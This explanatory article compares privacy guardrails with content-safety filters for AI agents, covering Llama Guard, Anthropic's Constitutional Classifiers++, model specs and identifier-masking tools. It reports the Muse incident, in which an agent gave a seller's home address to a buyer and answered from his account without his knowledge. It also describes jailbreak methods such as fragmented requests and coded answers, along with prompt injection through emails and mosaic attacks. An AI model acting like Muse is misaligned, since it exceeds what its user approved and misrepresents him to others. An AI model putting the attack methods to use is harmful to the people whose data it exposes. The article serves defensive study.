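# Privacy guardrails for conversational AI agents and how they differ from content-safety filters

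## What the two kinds of guardrail protect against

A conversational AI agent is a language model that holds a conversation and can read data and act through tools such as email, a calendar or a web browser. Developers add guardrails, which are components inside or outside the model that check, change or block what goes in or comes out. Content-safety filters are guardrails that check whether text falls into any of a list of harmful categories, such as weapons instructions or abuse. Privacy guardrails stop personal information from reaching someone who should not have it. The two are easy to confuse because both may be classifiers that judge messages, but they need different facts to do so. A product with an excellent content-safety filter may offer no privacy protection.

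### The Muse incident

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's new agent Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted a buyer's offer, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address, all without Robb's knowledge, according to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press report from that October. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives a timeline taken from a screenshot that Robb had posted. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 in the evening and messaged several times. At 9:27 Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", though Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

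Meta and Robb at first disagreed about the cause. David Singleton of the Muse team wrote that in earlier reports of this kind, the agent had turned out to be following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse had asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer had arrived. A later explanation partly fits both accounts. Robb had granted "always allow" permissions when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, assuming it would still check with him before accepting an offer or giving out his address. KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an updated version of the Associated Press report, adds that Robb had included the pickup address in a template he wrote for replies to prospective buyers.

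A content-safety filter on Muse's outgoing messages would have received a street address and an arrangement to collect a keyboard. "Safe" is the correct label for that text because it contains no threats, abuse or dangerous instructions, and a better filter would apply the same label with more confidence.

Masking, which replaces a personal identifier such as an address with a placeholder, fails in the opposite way, by blocking too much. A tool that masked every address would have kept the stranger away from Robb's door, but it would also have prevented the pickups Robb wanted, because buyers need the address to collect their purchases. Robb had put it in the template for that purpose. The only thing missing was his agreement to this sale on this evening, and no check of the outgoing message alone could have detected that.

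### What an agent holds and where a guardrail can sit

"AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, gives a working definition that covers any system that pursues a goal for a user with the help of external tools. An ordinary chatbot stops after answering a prompt, while an agent runs the same kind of model in a loop and can take further steps while the user is doing something else. This matters for privacy because an agent may send a message that its user sees only afterwards, if at all, whereas a chatbot's user reads the answer before passing any of it on.

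Agents need access to many kinds of data to do their work. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can read and send mail, fill in forms, make purchases, and remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. Agents in workplaces and clinics may draw on customer profiles, company records and medical histories. Much of this data concerns people who never chose to use the agent. Veronica Rivera, a security and privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to an inbox also reads whatever friends and family have sent.

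Suppose a user asks an agent to move a medical appointment. The request arrives as user input. The agent then retrieves data, here the calendar and a letter from the clinic. The model produces output, a draft email, and a tool call sends it. Along the way the agent may write a note to its memory ("prefers mornings"), and the surrounding software may keep a log of every step. Developers can put a guardrail at each of these points:

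- On user input, it can warn people who are about to type in more than they need to, or flag a question meant to extract somebody else's data.
- On retrieved data, it can withhold the parts of the clinic's letter that have no bearing on the appointment. It can also look for prompt injection, text planted in a document or email that the model may mistake for an instruction.
- On model output, it can inspect the draft before anybody reads it.
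- On tool calls, it can check the recipient along with the text, at the last moment before data leaves.
- On memory and logs, it can limit what persists after the task and who can read it later.

The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps. The Frontier Model Forum calls it a natural control point because the agent's actions pass through it. For example, when Meta's agent Muse proposes an action, a separate system named Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Guardrails can also work inside the model, on its activations, which are the vectors of numbers it computes while processing text.

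Many existing tools inspect only the final output shown to the user. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) identifies seven channels through which data can leave a system of cooperating agents: final outputs, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data returned from tools, shared memory, logs and saved files. In one example, a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned a clean appointment confirmation to the user. In the paper's tests, 41.7% of all runs leaked data through internal messages or memory while the final output stayed clean. This count is strict because it includes any unneeded sharing between agents in the same system, even if no outsider reads the data. A company that trusts all its internal agents would count fewer leaks, unless an attacker gained access to the logs.

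### Contextual integrity

Much of the research on agent privacy starts from contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. It treats privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the setting it came from. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes the norms for an information flow (a single transfer) with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes).

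On this view, privacy differs from secrecy. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a patient who tells the emergency services about a health condition in confidence, sharing highly sensitive information without harm to anyone's privacy. They also insist that an analysis needs all five parameters, because leaving one out makes the result inconclusive.

A patient with cancer might have an AI agent that handles her correspondence. Her treating doctor might ask about her medical history before an appointment. The same week, an insurance agent processing her claim for a broken wrist might ask whether she has any other conditions.

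| Parameter | Reply to the doctor | Reply to the insurance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient's AI agent | The patient's AI agent |
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Type of information | Cancer diagnosis | Cancer diagnosis |
| Recipient | Treating doctor | Insurance agent |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for her treatment | To settle a claim for a broken wrist |
| Judgement | Appropriate | Inappropriate |

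The sentence that discloses the diagnosis could be identical in both replies. A classifier that received only that sentence would have to classify both the same way, and would be wrong about one of them. Whether a disclosure is appropriate also depends on more than the recipient. If the patient later files a claim for her cancer treatment and tells her agent to send the diagnosis, the flow to the same insurance agent becomes appropriate because the transmission principle has changed.

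*NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) turns the idea into a rule that a computer can apply. It defines ψ(*a*, *ρ*) as 1 when it is appropriate to disclose attribute *a* to someone in role *ρ*, and 0 when it is not. An agent violates privacy if it reveals the value of an attribute to someone for whom ψ is 0. If *a* is the diagnosis, ψ is 1 for the doctor and 0 for the insurance agent. The rule is easy to test and works well where a person's role decides the matter. It would not have helped Robb, because a buyer should get his home address only in a sale he has approved, and ψ has the same value for every buyer.

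Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object to simplifications of this kind. They reviewed nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models and found that eight measured something narrower than appropriate flow, such as leakage of "sensitive" data, sharing of facts a task did not need, or breaches of a law. None of these is the same as a breach of a norm. Photographing a stranger on a train, they point out, may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. The full theory also has a last step that software can hardly take over. When a new practice breaks an established norm, the analyst asks who gains, who loses, and whether the practice serves the purposes of the setting before condemning it. Agents are a new practice, and people have had little time to form settled expectations about what an agent may tell a buyer. Engineers still need rules that software can apply, so the narrower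 measures will stay in use. A good score on one of them is stronger evidence about what it directly measures than about privacy in Nissenbaum's sense.

### How personal information goes astray

A user may give the provider more data than the task requires. Axios reported that Meta can use people's queries to its models by default, although users can turn this off. Muse runs on a separate virtual machine for each person, and Meta's policies forbid the company to look inside. Singleton acknowledged that it technically could, according to SiliconANGLE, and Meta plans a version in which only the user holds the encryption key. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card account takes in the whole transaction history within seconds, and that a user who later withdraws access cannot take back what the agent has already read. People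 may also misjudge what they have switched on. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. Magazine, wrote that Muse had read notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without his granting that access; Meta maintains that the integration is entirely opt-in. A guardrail on outgoing messages does not prevent any of these exposures, because the provider has the data before the agent writes anything.

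Robb's case was a disclosure to a third party. This can happen without an attacker when an agent is trying to complete a task and has a broader permission than its owner realised. Attackers can also cause it. The Frontier Model Forum describes an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions that direct the user's agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them. Other attackers talk to the agent directly, as in a multi-turn attack, where someone draws out a fact over several messages that may each look harmless on their own.

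When one system serves many people, as at a bank or a clinic, one user's data can reach another user. This is most likely to happen through shared memory, because it persists after the conversation ends. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) reports that in controlled tests an attacker could recover nearly everything exposed inside an agent's memory. The usual remedy is to keep users' data separate. Meta, for example, gives each user's Muse its own machine, which no other person's agent can reach. This protects against mix-ups between users without needing a classifier to recognise personal information.

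Inference is the hardest thing to catch for any tool that looks for identifiers. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026) describes early testing in which Muse used an Amazon shipping address to work out where a user's family was. A shipping address is routine data in a shopping account, and nothing in it is labelled as a fact about relatives. The sensitive information appeared only when the agent combined the address with other things it had read. An attacker can exploit the same effect by splitting a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones and combining the answers, which Das and Fioretto call a mosaic attack.

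### Counting a guardrail's errors

Tests of both kinds of guardrail often use the same four measures. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 conversations with an agent. In 100 of them, someone tries to get information they should not have.

| | Flagged | Never flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate conversations | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

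Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 64% (80 of 125). Recall, the share of attacks that the guardrail flags, is 80% (80 of 100). The false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that it flags, is 5% (45 of 900). The bypass rate, the share of attacks that it misses, is 20% (20 of 100).

Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. If only 10 of the 1,000 conversations were attacks, a guardrail with the same recall and false-positive rate would flag 8 attacks and about 50 legitimate conversations. Its precision would fall to roughly 14%.

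Recall and bypass rate add up to 100% here because both count whole conversations. Das and Fioretto define the bypass rate this way, so a ten-message attack counts as caught if any one message is flagged. If they had scored single messages, that attack would show a recall of only 10%. Counting whole conversations also raises the false alarm rate. A 5% chance of a false flag on each message becomes a 40% chance over ten legitimate messages, if the errors are independent. Das and Fioretto also require the flag to come no later than the leak, because a flag on the ninth message is little use if the agent gave the address away on the sixth. An attack that gets past the filter may still not cause a leak, because the model behind the filter may refuse to answer.

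Developers can usually trade one type of error for another by moving a threshold. El Yagoubi and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a passage disclosed a protected fact, and varied how close the match had to be. At the loosest setting, the judge wrongly flagged 12.4% of harmless passages and missed 2.8% of leaks. At the strictest, it wrongly flagged 1.2% and missed 21.3%. They also tested simple pattern matching, which looks for planted markers and for fixed formats such as social security and card numbers. Its precision was 98.9%, but its recall was only 18% because most of the leaks were paraphrases with no such string to match.

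### The two goals compared

Instructions for making a weapon are usually dangerous whoever receives them, while the harm from disclosing a diagnosis or a home address usually depends on where it goes. In places, this contrast between the two kinds of guardrail is one of degree. Content-safety decisions sometimes depend on who is asking, as when a question about lethal doses could come from a nurse on a ward or from someone in despair. Some disclosures, such as a password posted on a public page, are wrong under almost any norm.

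| | Content-safety filter | Privacy guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm | The reader, or people whom someone could hurt with the text | The person the information is about, who may be absent from the conversation |
| What the judgement requires | Usually the exchange itself and a list of harmful categories | Sender, recipient, subject, type of information and the condition for passing it on |
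| Does the right answer change with the recipient? | Seldom | Often, and for the same recipient it can change with the condition |

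## How content-safety filters work

A content-safety filter checks text against a written policy. Its developers write a list of hazard categories, label examples by category and train a classifier on them. The classifier then scores each message, and the surrounding software blocks any message whose score passes a threshold. Meta's Llama Guard models are a useful example because Meta has published their categories, their input format and, for the first version, a description of the training data.

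### From a written policy to a refusal

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) splits the safety policy into a taxonomy, which names the risks, and guidelines, which define what is allowed within each one. Its six categories are violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Under the self-harm guidelines, for example, if someone expresses an intent to harm themselves, even a wholly supportive reply counts as unsafe unless it points to health resources. A classifier given only the category's name would be unlikely to apply that rule.

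To get training examples, the team took opening prompts from a dataset Anthropic had collected for its own work on harmlessness. A Llama model wrote the responses, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, which normally attacks the company's models to find weaknesses, then gave each prompt and each response a category and a label of "safe" or "unsafe". The team used a random three quarters of the resulting 13,997 labelled pairs for training and the rest for testing. The categories were very uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and only 89 about suicide and self-harm. The test set would contain about 22 of those 89, too few to measure performance on that category with any precision.

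The team also removed random categories from the lists that accompanied some examples. If they removed the category that the text violated, they changed the example's label to "safe". This trained the classifier to judge text against whatever list it received, so that developers could later substitute their own categories.

Harmful requests are harder to label when recognising the harm takes specialist knowledge. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for ways to hide large "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request may be a step towards fraud, but a general-purpose filter could easily miss this. To label their data, they had three language models from different developers reason about each example and choose one of 13 harm categories or "Unharmful". They kept an example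 only if at least two models agreed, which removed 4.8% of the specialist examples. This makes the labels more consistent but leaves the classifier with fewer ambiguous cases to train on.

Once trained, Llama Guard receives the category list, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the agent's, the conversation, and the format for the answer. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies that the conversation must omit the agent's reply when the filter judges the user's message. When the filter judges the reply, the conversation must include both, because the user's message helps to interpret the reply. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the agent suggests stealing one from a zoo. The user's message is safe, but the reply counts as criminal planning.

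Llama Guard begins its answer with "safe" or "unsafe". If the answer is "unsafe", it then lists the codes of the violated categories. Like any language model, Llama Guard computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it might write next, so the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as the first token serves as a score between 0 and 1.

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, write the last step as a formula. If *S*(*y*) is the risk score of a response *y*, and *τ* is the threshold, the guardrail *G* works as follows:

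*G*(*y*) = *y* if *S*(*y*) ≤ *τ*, and *G*(*y*) = ∅ otherwise.

The symbol ∅ means the user does not get the response. A response that scores 0.6 passes if the threshold is 0.7 and fails if the threshold is 0.5. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful text, but also more harmless text that resembles it, such as a frank medical discussion.

Kumar and colleagues, who work for the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI, go further and argue that letting less harm through must make a system less useful, slower or more prone to false alarms. That is true of moving the threshold on a fixed classifier, but it doesn't hold for guardrails in general, because a better design can improve on an older one in every respect, as Anthropic's work below shows.

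Developers also choose where to apply the filter. According to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's model card for the 2025 version, checking the user's prompt stops unsafe requests before the model responds. Checking the output lets the model try to handle an unsafe request safely, and the filter acts only if the reply is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts reduced violations more but also led to more refusals.

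The card also reports that Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe English responses in Meta's own test set and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. In seven other languages, it caught 43% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 3% of safe ones. These figures are averages that give 13 categories equal weight, so they do not show how well the filter does on any single category.

### From the first Llama Guard to the guard models of 2026

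Before Llama Guard, developers who wanted to filter a chatbot could use existing tools for moderating online comments, such as the Perspective API. Inan and colleagues, who developed Llama Guard, objected that these tools treated a user's question and an agent's answer alike, and that each enforced one fixed policy. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) also cites a large drop in accuracy when classifiers trained on social media posts were applied to real conversations with AI.

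Meta then widened its list in the next two versions of Llama Guard.

| Version | Year | Categories | Main additions to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | 6 | |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2024 | 11 | Privacy, intellectual property, specialised advice |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | 13 or 14 | Defamation, elections and, in the longer list, abuse of code interpreters |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 14 | None |

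Privacy first appears as one of Llama Guard 2's eleven categories, and Meta kept it in Llama Guard 3. Meta has published two category lists for Llama Guard 3, and only the longer one, which has 14 categories, includes code interpreter abuse. Llama Guard 4 uses the same 14 categories and can also judge text together with images. All of its categories except code interpreter abuse follow a standard taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium.

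For some of the later categories, the text alone may not be enough for a filter to make a judgment. Under Meta's definition, a sentence is defamatory only if it is verifiably false, and a claim about polling hours violates the elections category only if the hours are wrong. Meta warns in its model card that these two categories and intellectual property may require current facts that the classifier lacks, and it recommends more complex systems where these harms matter a great deal.

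Other developers have built guard models with the same design. Stepanov and Smechov's survey includes models from NVIDIA, Google, IBM and Alibaba, and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, which also detects whether a response is a refusal. Most are language models, typically with 7 to 22 billion parameters, fine-tuned to write a verdict. Every check adds cost and delay.

In 2023, developers could already give Llama Guard a custom policy by replacing Meta's categories with new names and descriptions, or by adding two to four examples of each category, including harmless text that looks harmful. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, from 2025, can either label text quickly or reason through a custom policy in writing before it decides. A pharmacy could use such a model to permit questions about doses while forbidding diagnoses, a distinction that Meta's standard category for specialised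 advice does not make. However, Kumar and colleagues estimate that guardrails that reason in this way typically run five to ten times slower than ordinary classifiers.

Stepanov and Smechov's Opir is a family of small guard models that process a text and a set of candidate labels together in one pass, instead of generating a verdict token by token. The median check on 1,024 tokens takes under 30 milliseconds, and the smallest model takes under 10. Opir's taxonomy has 996 labels. To reduce false alarms, some describe harmless text on sensitive subjects, such as general medical information. Others cover attacks on agents, including instructions planted in emails and calendar events.

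Speed matters for agents because a single task may need a check at every step. Input length can matter too. Opir's training setup limits its input to 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 words, and an agent can easily retrieve a longer email thread. Kuamr and colleagues built a set of long attack prompts to test limits of this size.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers for a much narrower purpose than Llama Guard's. They are meant to stop people from using its Claude models to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", the written policy that Anthropic uses to generate synthetic training examples. This document is separate from the one that describes how Claude should behave.

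Attackers use jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get around a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most of the dangerous questions in a subject area, so an attacker can reuse it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began by attacking the previous generation of the system, which had one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. Attackers could get past the prompt classifier by scattering pieces of a harmful request through harmless material for the model to reassemble. They could also get past the response classifier, which had no access to the prompt, by having the model answer in coded language that looked innocent on its own.

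Such tricks can leave the attacker with a less capable model. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack of this kind and to 32.3% under another. The gap between the two results is concerning because it suggests that a more skilful attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

Their first improvement was an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with its prompt. It checks the prompt first, then checks the response in small batches as the model writes it, each time using the whole conversation so far as context. A coded answer is much easier to recognise next to the request that set up the code. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the previous generation, mainly because a larger model had to read every response.

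The second improvement was a two-stage cascade. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic and escalates anything suspicious to a stronger one that needs more computation. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but does not cause a refusal, so Anthropic can make that stage very sensitive. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses activations Claude has already computed and so adds almost no computation. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight, which works better than either score alone because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes.

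The table below compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that drew answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Refusals per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 730 |
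| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 380 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 360 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 500 |

In a shadow deployment during December 2025, the final system's classifiers ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users. They would have refused 0.05% of exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. However, their own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073%, so much of the improvement came before the new design. The exchange classifier and the cascade each refused slightly less than the final system.

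Some of those 500 refusals may have been correct responses to real attempts to get dangerous information. Even if all 500 were mistakes, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.05%, far below the 11% that Meta reports for Llama Guard 4. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic measured ordinary traffic, very little of which is even loosely related to weapons, while Meta used a test set that covers 13 broad categories. Wrongful refusals also probably affect people such as chemists and biologists more than other users. Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with other classifiers and found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

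The paper's headline fortyfold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any design in the table. The final system uses about 29 times less compute than the previous generation.

Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no attack that got answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model's. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would have produced three or four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one is encouraging but could partly reflect luck. Another reason for caution is that the cascade's bounty programme had also failed to find a universal jailbreak, yet experts outside it found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

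The results still support Anthropic's central idea that a filter should judge a response together with the request that led to it. This approach is less useful for protecting privacy, because the deciding fact, such as a seller's agreement to a sale, may not appear in either the request or the response.

### The "Privacy" hazard category

Meta has published two definitions of the Privacy category for Llama Guard 4. The model card limits it to sensitive, nonpublic information that could endanger someone's physical, digital or financial security. The filter's standard prompt prohibits "sensitive, personal information about private individuals", without mentioning whether the information is already public or whether its release could endanger anyone.

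The two definitions cover different information. A senator's bank password falls under the first, but a strict reading of the second excludes it because a senator is not a private individual. A neighbour's old medical diagnosis falls under the second, but may not fall under the first if nobody could use it to threaten the neighbour's security. Developers can choose either wording or write their own, so two filters that both have a "Privacy" category may protect public figures to very different degrees.

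The word "nonpublic" creates a further difficulty, because a filter cannot tell from a phone number alone whether it is already public. Meta does not include Privacy among the categories that may need up-to-date knowledge, though its reasoning about defamation seems to apply here too. Opir's taxonomy is far more detailed, with 129 of its most specific labels in a branch that covers both personal information and intellectual property. More labels help a filter describe what kind of information a text contains, but the filter still lacks the facts about who is entitled to it.

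A content-safety filter's privacy category works best on requests to find, identify or expose a stranger. Suppose a user gives a general-purpose chatbot the name of a woman he saw on a train and asks where she lives. She is not part of the conversation and has not consented, and the chatbot has no relationship with her that would make it a proper source for her address. Refusing is nearly always right, and the filter can usually tell this from the request without knowing much about the user.

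There are exceptions, such as a journalist checking a source's identity or someone looking for a lost relative. A filter cannot verify either story, and an obsessive former partner could tell the same one. A cautious threshold makes sense because a wrongful refusal usually delays the user, who has other ways to make contact, while a wrongful disclosure could put the woman in danger.

### Model policies on personal information

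Developers also train the model itself to handle such requests, so a filter is only one layer of protection. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its public Model Spec. In the first draft, which Virtualization Review (2024) reproduced in part, OpenAI instructed the model not to provide private or sensitive information about people, "even if the information is available somewhere online". It added that what counts as private or sensitive depends partly on context.

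This rule is rightly broader than Meta's "nonpublic" test, because public details can put a person at risk when combined. A person's employer, gym and street may each appear on a different website, and a model that collects all three in one answer makes it much easier for someone to follow that person home.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found that the explanation of root-level rules, the Spec's highest level, now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. He considers this a mistake because it comes with less emphasis on physical harm, though he notes that most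 of the key elements appear in both versions.

Besides addressing requests about strangers, the revision adds a subsection titled "consider context carefully". It covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should shape the model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The guidance also applies to context from tools, according to KIberblick's German report *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should use what it knows about a user where relevant, without overgeneralising from it or revealing private information.

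That is much closer to the position of an agent with access to someone's inbox. The model still has to make the difficult judgment of whether a particular disclosure reveals something it shouldn't or simply does what the user asked. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges, in a passage that KIberblick quotes, that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

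Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules for action, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude as more concerned with character and virtue. For personal information, OpenAI's approach should make it easier to check a model's behaviour against a stated rule. Anthropic's relies more on the model's judgement, which may help with cases that no rule anticipated but makes it harder to predict what the model will disclose. Neither document guarantees how a model will behave, so developers still have reason to add guardrails outside the model.

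### Data an agent is entitled to hold

The Privacy category fits much less well when an agent works with its own user's data. The table applies Meta's standard prompt wording literally to four situations, three of which involve the cancer patient from the previous section.

| Situation | Label under the category | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks a chatbot for a stranger's home address | Unsafe | Withhold |
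| The patient asks her own agent to read out her diagnosis | Unsafe | Disclose |
| Her doctor asks the agent for the diagnosis before an appointment | Unsafe | Disclose |
| An insurer handling her broken wrist asks about other conditions | Unsafe | Withhold |

A trained classifier may allow more than its policy literally permits, but if it let the agent share the diagnosis with the doctor, it would also let the agent share it with the insurer. A strict classifier would stop the patient from using her agent to manage her treatment.

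Matt Robb's address raises the same difficulty. A strict Privacy category might well flag Muse's message to his buyer, since a private person's home address can affect his physical safety. But like masking, the category would interfere with the sales he had approved.

A filter can enforce a custom policy about who may receive information only if it knows who is asking. For example, the patient's agent could run a filter with the rule that only her treating doctor may receive her diagnosis. But Llama Guard's standard format has only two roles, User and Agent, so an insurer writing to the agent would have the same role as the patient herself. A developer could add the recipient's identity to the text, but another part of the system would first have to verify that identity, because an attacker can claim to be the doctor.

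Developers could instead keep the Privacy category for requests about strangers and remove it when the filter checks an agent's replies to its own user. Llama Guard is suited to this because the altered examples trained it to ignore categories missing from its list. The filter would then stop blocking legitimate work, but it would also miss any personal details about someone else that the agent included in a reply by mistake.

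## Finding and masking personal identifiers

A content-safety filter classifies each message as a whole, so a strict Privacy category blocks useful text along with the personal details. Masking tools instead find each personal identifier, such as a name or an account number, and replace only that, leaving the rest of the message usable. Developers run these tools on text before storing it, training a model on it or sending it to an outside provider.

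### Pattern rules and named-entity recognition

Some identifiers have a regular format. An email address has an @ sign followed by a domain, and a program can search for this with a regular expression, which is a compact description of a pattern of characters. Names have no such format. "Rose" may refer to a person, a flower or a colour, and only the surrounding words show which. Developers find names with named-entity recognition, in which a model learns from text where annotators have marked people, places and organisations, then predicts where such names appear in new text.

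Presidio, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, combines the two methods. *Presidio Analyzer* describes a set of recognisers that each look for one or more types of identifier. A pattern recogniser can include validation rules and context words as well as the pattern. For example, a recogniser for payment cards could look for 16 digits, check them against the arithmetic rule that real card numbers follow, and raise its score if the word "card" is nearby.

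Each detection has a type, a start and end position, and a score. In Microsoft's *Customizing Presidio Analyzer*, a simple rule for numbers finds "510" in "I live in 510 Broad st." and gives it a score of 0.5. Masking only that result would hide the house number but leave the street name visible. The tutorial warns that recognisers both miss identifiers and flag harmless text, and recommends testing each recogniser on representative data.

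Once Presidio has found an identifier, it can replace, remove or encrypt it, according to Microsoft. Developers can also add an allow list of terms to leave alone, such as a company's public phone number, and a deny list of terms to always treat as identifiers, such as the names of a clinic's patients. Rules like these are easy to inspect but brittle, because a pattern that looks for digits misses a phone number written out in words.

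### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI (2026) published the first model card for its Privacy Filter on 22 April. Anyone can download and adapt the model. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, so it can run on a laptop or in a web browser. This means the unmasked text never has to leave the user's device.

de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, explain how OpenAI built it. They first trained an ordinary language model, which predicts the next token from the ones before it. They then replaced its output layer so that it labels every token of a text in a single pass, and let each token draw on the words after it as well as those before. The later words often matter: "Jordan called" and "Jordan borders Iraq" begin the same way.

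The model classifies identifiers into eight categories: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, URLs, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, which mark a token as the beginning, middle or end of an identifier, or as a complete identifier. A background label marks all other tokens, for a total of 33 labels.

The card's example is "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St. Call him at 123 456 7890." If each word is one token, the labels are as follows.

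| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| Ben | Begin, private person |
| Morgan | End, private person |
| lives at | Background |
| 12 | Begin, private address |
| 3rd | Inside, private address |
| St | End, private address |
| . Call him at | Background |
| 123 | Begin, private phone |
| 456 | Inside, private phone |
| 7890 | End, private phone |
| . | Background |

The software then swaps each run of labelled tokens for a placeholder, which gives "PRIVATE_PERSON lives at PRIVATE_ADDRESS. Call him at PRIVATE_PHONE."

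The model outputs 33 scores for each token, which must then be converted into these labels. Choosing the top score for each token separately can produce inconsistent boundaries, as UC San Diego warns developers who use the model through its service. Suppose the model processes the address "12 3rd St". It gives "12" a probability of 0.9 for beginning an address, "3rd" 0.5 for background and 0.4 for the inside of an address, and "St" 0.8 for ending one. The top labels are then begin, background, end, which the labelling rules forbid because they place a background token inside an address.

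A Viterbi decoder solves this by choosing the highest-scoring label sequence that obeys the rules. The sequence "begin, inside, end" scores 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288. Labelling all three words as background scores at most 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, and the other permitted sequences also score far below 0.288. The decoder therefore masks the whole address, including the word that looked more like background on its own. It doesn't have to try every sequence, because as it moves through the text it keeps only the best permitted sequence ending in each of the 33 labels.

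OpenAI's decoder also adds scores for moving from one label to the next. Developers can adjust six of these scores to make the decoder more likely to start a masked span or less likely to end one. Longer and more frequent masks raise recall and lower precision, much as a lower threshold does for a content-safety filter.

### Putting the real values back

Suppose a landlord wants an outside model to draft a letter to a tenant named Ben Morgan. A program on the landlord's computer masks the request, saves a table that links each placeholder to its real value, and sends only the masked text, so the model's provider never receives the name. The model's draft begins "Dear PRIVATE_PERSON", and the program uses the table to replace the placeholder with "Ben Morgan" before the landlord sees the letter. Presidio also lets developers encrypt the values instead, so that a program with the key can decrypt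 them later.

A program can restore masked values only if each placeholder stands for one value. In an example from OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter, Maya Chen writes to Jordan, and both names become PRIVATE_PERSON. If a reply contained that placeholder, a program could not tell which name to restore. Numbered placeholders would fix this.

The same example shows that masking can remove useful information. The email was written to confirm that a product will launch on 18 September 2026, but the masked version replaces the date with PRIVATE_DATE. The model card defines that category as dates that identify a private person, and a product's launch date does not. A model given the masked email could not help anyone check the schedule.

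### OpenAI's results

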